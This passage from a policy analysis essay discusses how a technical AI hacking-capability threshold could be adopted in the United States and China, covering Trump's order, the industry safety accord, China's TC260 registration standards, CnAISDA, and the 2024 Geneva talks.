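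The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. As Just Security explains, Trump could not have imposed it without an existing law or a new one from Congress, because the courts would have stopped him.

The benchmark is the most natural place in Washington for the engineers' hacking threshold, though an awkward one. The NSA could adopt the threshold without disclosing it. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers, so American developers might learn how their own models had scored, but Chinese engineers could not tell whether American companies faced the agreed limit. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so it could not include a threshold for biological weapons.

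The order rules out a compulsory system, but if Congress later created one, officials could build on this benchmark. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark of this kind.

### What has changed since June

The system soon became less voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

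The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly predicted in early June that the testing programme would become compulsory in practice. Both are probably right about the effect, since any developer that watched Anthropic switch off its models would hesitate to refuse a request. But OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. An official who liked the engineers' threshold could get a company to use it within days, but the next official could drop it just as quickly.

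The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An American developer would need to know that before letting a Chinese state institute test an unreleased model.

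On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

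Under the accord, the engineers can take their threshold to the companies' regular meetings or to the outside auditors. California's frontier AI law offers a firmer option because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that wrote the threshold into its framework would have to respect it or publicly justify changing it.

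### How Beijing could make a threshold compulsory

The Chinese government can already keep an AI product off the market. A developer generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a generative AI service for the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank critical of the system, calls this a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use.

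Company engineers help write the technical standards that developers must meet to pass. TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, issues many of these standards. Under requirements it published in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Developers test their own models or hire someone else to do it, then submit the results.

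The engineers' hacking threshold could take the same form. If TC260 added it to the requirements and the regulator enforced them, every developer that wanted to register a new service would have to run the test. No American agency has a comparable procedure.

But this system grew out of censorship. In 2024, Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* found that the regulator's binding rules on AI dealt mainly with content, including loyalty to the Communist Party's positions. Sheehan writes that regulators have since used the same tools for labels on AI-generated material, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents. They have shown they can extend the system to new dangers, but testing whether a model can break into a network takes different skills from checking its output on politics.

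In September 2025, TC260 and the cyber-emergency team CNCERT published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and includes a scheme for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. However, the framework is guidance, and Beijing has not clearly given any agency the job of testing models against it. Registration also doesn't cover powerful models that a developer uses only inside the company, because they are not offered as a public service.

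Other parts of the government would expect to be consulted. The industry ministry writes technical standards and promotes the companies' growth. The planning commission decides where much of the computing infrastructure goes. The science ministry funds research, the police and the state security ministry deal with cyber threats, and the military follows commercial AI through its own offices.

The foreign and commerce ministries talk to the Americans but cannot give these bodies orders. Even Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the trade talks, shares authority with Ding Xuexiang, the higher-ranking vice premier in charge of technology policy. If He Lifeng accepted a threshold in a meeting with Bessent, he would still have to persuade colleagues at home. The internet regulator may have faster access to the top leaders. It answers to a Party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds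 a post, so Asia Society expects its warnings about AI to reach them quickly.

### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA, the apparent counterpart to CAISI, is a network rather than a government office with its own testers. Its organisers presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, helped form it.

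The network can find the right Chinese engineers for a meeting and circulate a draft among experts. It has good relations with leading developers, and one of its members, Shanghai AI Lab, could run the hacking test itself. Two other members work closely with the industry ministry, so a draft could reach officials without going through diplomats.

CnAISDA does not test models as a network, and it cannot negotiate for China, approve a product or punish a company. Its testers also lack some of the access CAISI has built up. Asia Society finds no sign that they work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they can test models with the police under classified conditions.

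Asia Society hopes that the talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few member institutions and give them real authority. That would help, but American officials could start getting to know China's AI safety researchers before then. According to the same analysis, neither CAISI nor other US agencies have seriously engaged with them, even when both attended the same international meetings.

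### Why Geneva went wrong

The May 2024 talks in Geneva are the best evidence of what happens when the wrong people meet. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The Chinese side included the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the planning commission, according to Geopolitechs, but all of them worked under diplomats responsible for the whole relationship with the United States.

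According to Project Syndicate, the two sides had come to discuss different things. Many Chinese experts saw AI's dangers as distant, while American chip controls were already hurting their industry. Some thought Washington was separating AI's dangers from chip controls to lock China into second place. The Party's leaders were also unwilling to leave international talks to technical experts or company executives. So the Chinese delegation kept returning to export controls, and the technical discussion made no progress.

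Accounts differ on how much technical expertise the American delegation had. MacCarthy and Schonander call it "a team of technical experts" who met political officials. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical expertise and relied on generalists. "Generalists" is a little unfair to Chhabra and Center, who specialised in technology policy, but that is different from understanding why a model failed a test. None of these accounts names anyone on the American side whose job was testing models.

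MacCarthy and Schonander's view implies that China needs to bring its experts forward, while Asia Society's implies that the United States does too. Asia Society's view seems closer to the truth, though a few engineers would not have made the meeting productive while China's leaders wanted to talk about chips.

Asia Society also blames the poor staffing for the channel not surviving into Trump's second term. This is less convincing, because the new administration had little interest in the talks and could have dropped them even if they had been better staffed. The testers did survive the change of administration, as Biden's AI Safety Institute became CAISI and kept its agreements with developers, but the State Department envoy's post disappeared.

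### Linking engineers to people with power

Governments and companies could bring engineers' work into their decisions in at least five ways:

| Route | What it gains | What it loses in candour or speed | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in official delegations | Engineers can stop officials from agreeing to something unworkable | Everyone speaks for a state, and officials clear remarks in advance | Usually ends with the delegation |
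| Technical working group under the dialogue | The same people meet often enough to finish a draft | Less formal, but members still need permission to share new findings | May stop, but can restart if career staff run it |
| Public comment | Ideas from people nobody thought to invite | Companies will not put secrets in a public file | The comments remain, but new officials can ignore them |
| Standards bodies | Regulators, buyers and auditors can all use the result | Little room for frank talk, and often years of drafting | Very likely survives |
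| Voluntary adoption by companies | Can begin within days | Companies reveal only what suits them | Survives, unless managers change their minds |

Technical experts in a delegation are useful mainly when the officials with them have the authority to make decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send both, and they report a rumour that China might send Cai Qi. The United States would then need to send a comparably senior official, along with people who could explain a test. Asia Society will watch for whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His presence would suggest that Beijing wanted a technical conversation.

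A working group has more time. Kimmel would give it one or two subjects and start with information that each side would lose little by sharing. Disputes over other issues could still interrupt it, since China suspended climate talks as well as military ones after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It would restart more easily if career staff from testing bodies ran it, because they are more likely than political appointees to be in the same jobs two years later.

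Kimmel proposes a request for public comment like the one Washington issued after this year's May summit, which asked about the planned Board of Trade, including which tariffs to change. He would ask companies and researchers which safety efforts will work less well without the other country's government, what early warnings the newest open-weight models provide, and which practices industry would like both governments to endorse. Officials could do this in a few weeks, and the process would be familiar to Chinese regulators, who also publish many draft rules for comment. Public comments are a good way to choose what to work on, but a poor way to learn what went wrong inside a company.

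Standards last longest but take the most time to produce. Both countries vote in the international committee on AI standards, where a document often takes about three years. By then, the models that prompted it would be long out of date. The engineers could reduce this problem by standardising how to run and report the hacking test, and putting the one-in-ten figure in a separate document that they could revise each year.

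Companies could meanwhile try the test on their next models. If the working group drafted it and a few developers in each country used it for six months, the standards bodies would receive a test that people already knew how to run, and the official delegations would only have to approve it.

The two countries might still end up with unequal rules. TC260 could make the threshold a condition of registration while American developers remained free to ignore it, and Chinese companies would complain that their government was holding them back. Beijing could avoid this by waiting until the main American developers had put the threshold in their published frameworks. That would be slower, but it would help Chinese officials justify the rule at home.

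### When officials move in

A channel this close to government may stop being technologist-led. Officials could choose the engineers, set the subjects and approve every statement, which would turn the meetings into ordinary diplomacy with delegates who know more about the technology. The White House's reported role at CAISI makes this a practical concern on the American side. Chinese experts have even less freedom to contradict their leadership in front of foreigners.

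Engineers could lead the technical work without making the final decision. In the 1988 nuclear experiment, the two governments chose what they needed to know, and the weapons laboratories worked out how to measure it. An AI working group could divide the work in a similar way. Engineers would design the test, run it and write the report, and officials could reject the report but not edit it. Kimmel also wants governments to draw on outside experts while keeping the power to decide.

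A technologist-led process works better for choosing a test method than for setting a risk threshold. Engineers can explain how many attempts it takes to tell a one-in-ten success rate from one in twenty. Whether one in ten is too dangerous to release depends on how much harm people will accept for a useful product, and engineers have no special right to decide that. Officials should be involved in that choice, even if they slow it down.

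The rule against editing would also be hard to enforce in Beijing, where an engineer at a state institute could hardly publish a report over a ministry's objection. Sheehan favors keeping unofficial dialogues alongside the official one for less sensitive matters. Chinese and American engineers could use those meetings to say that the official test was bad.
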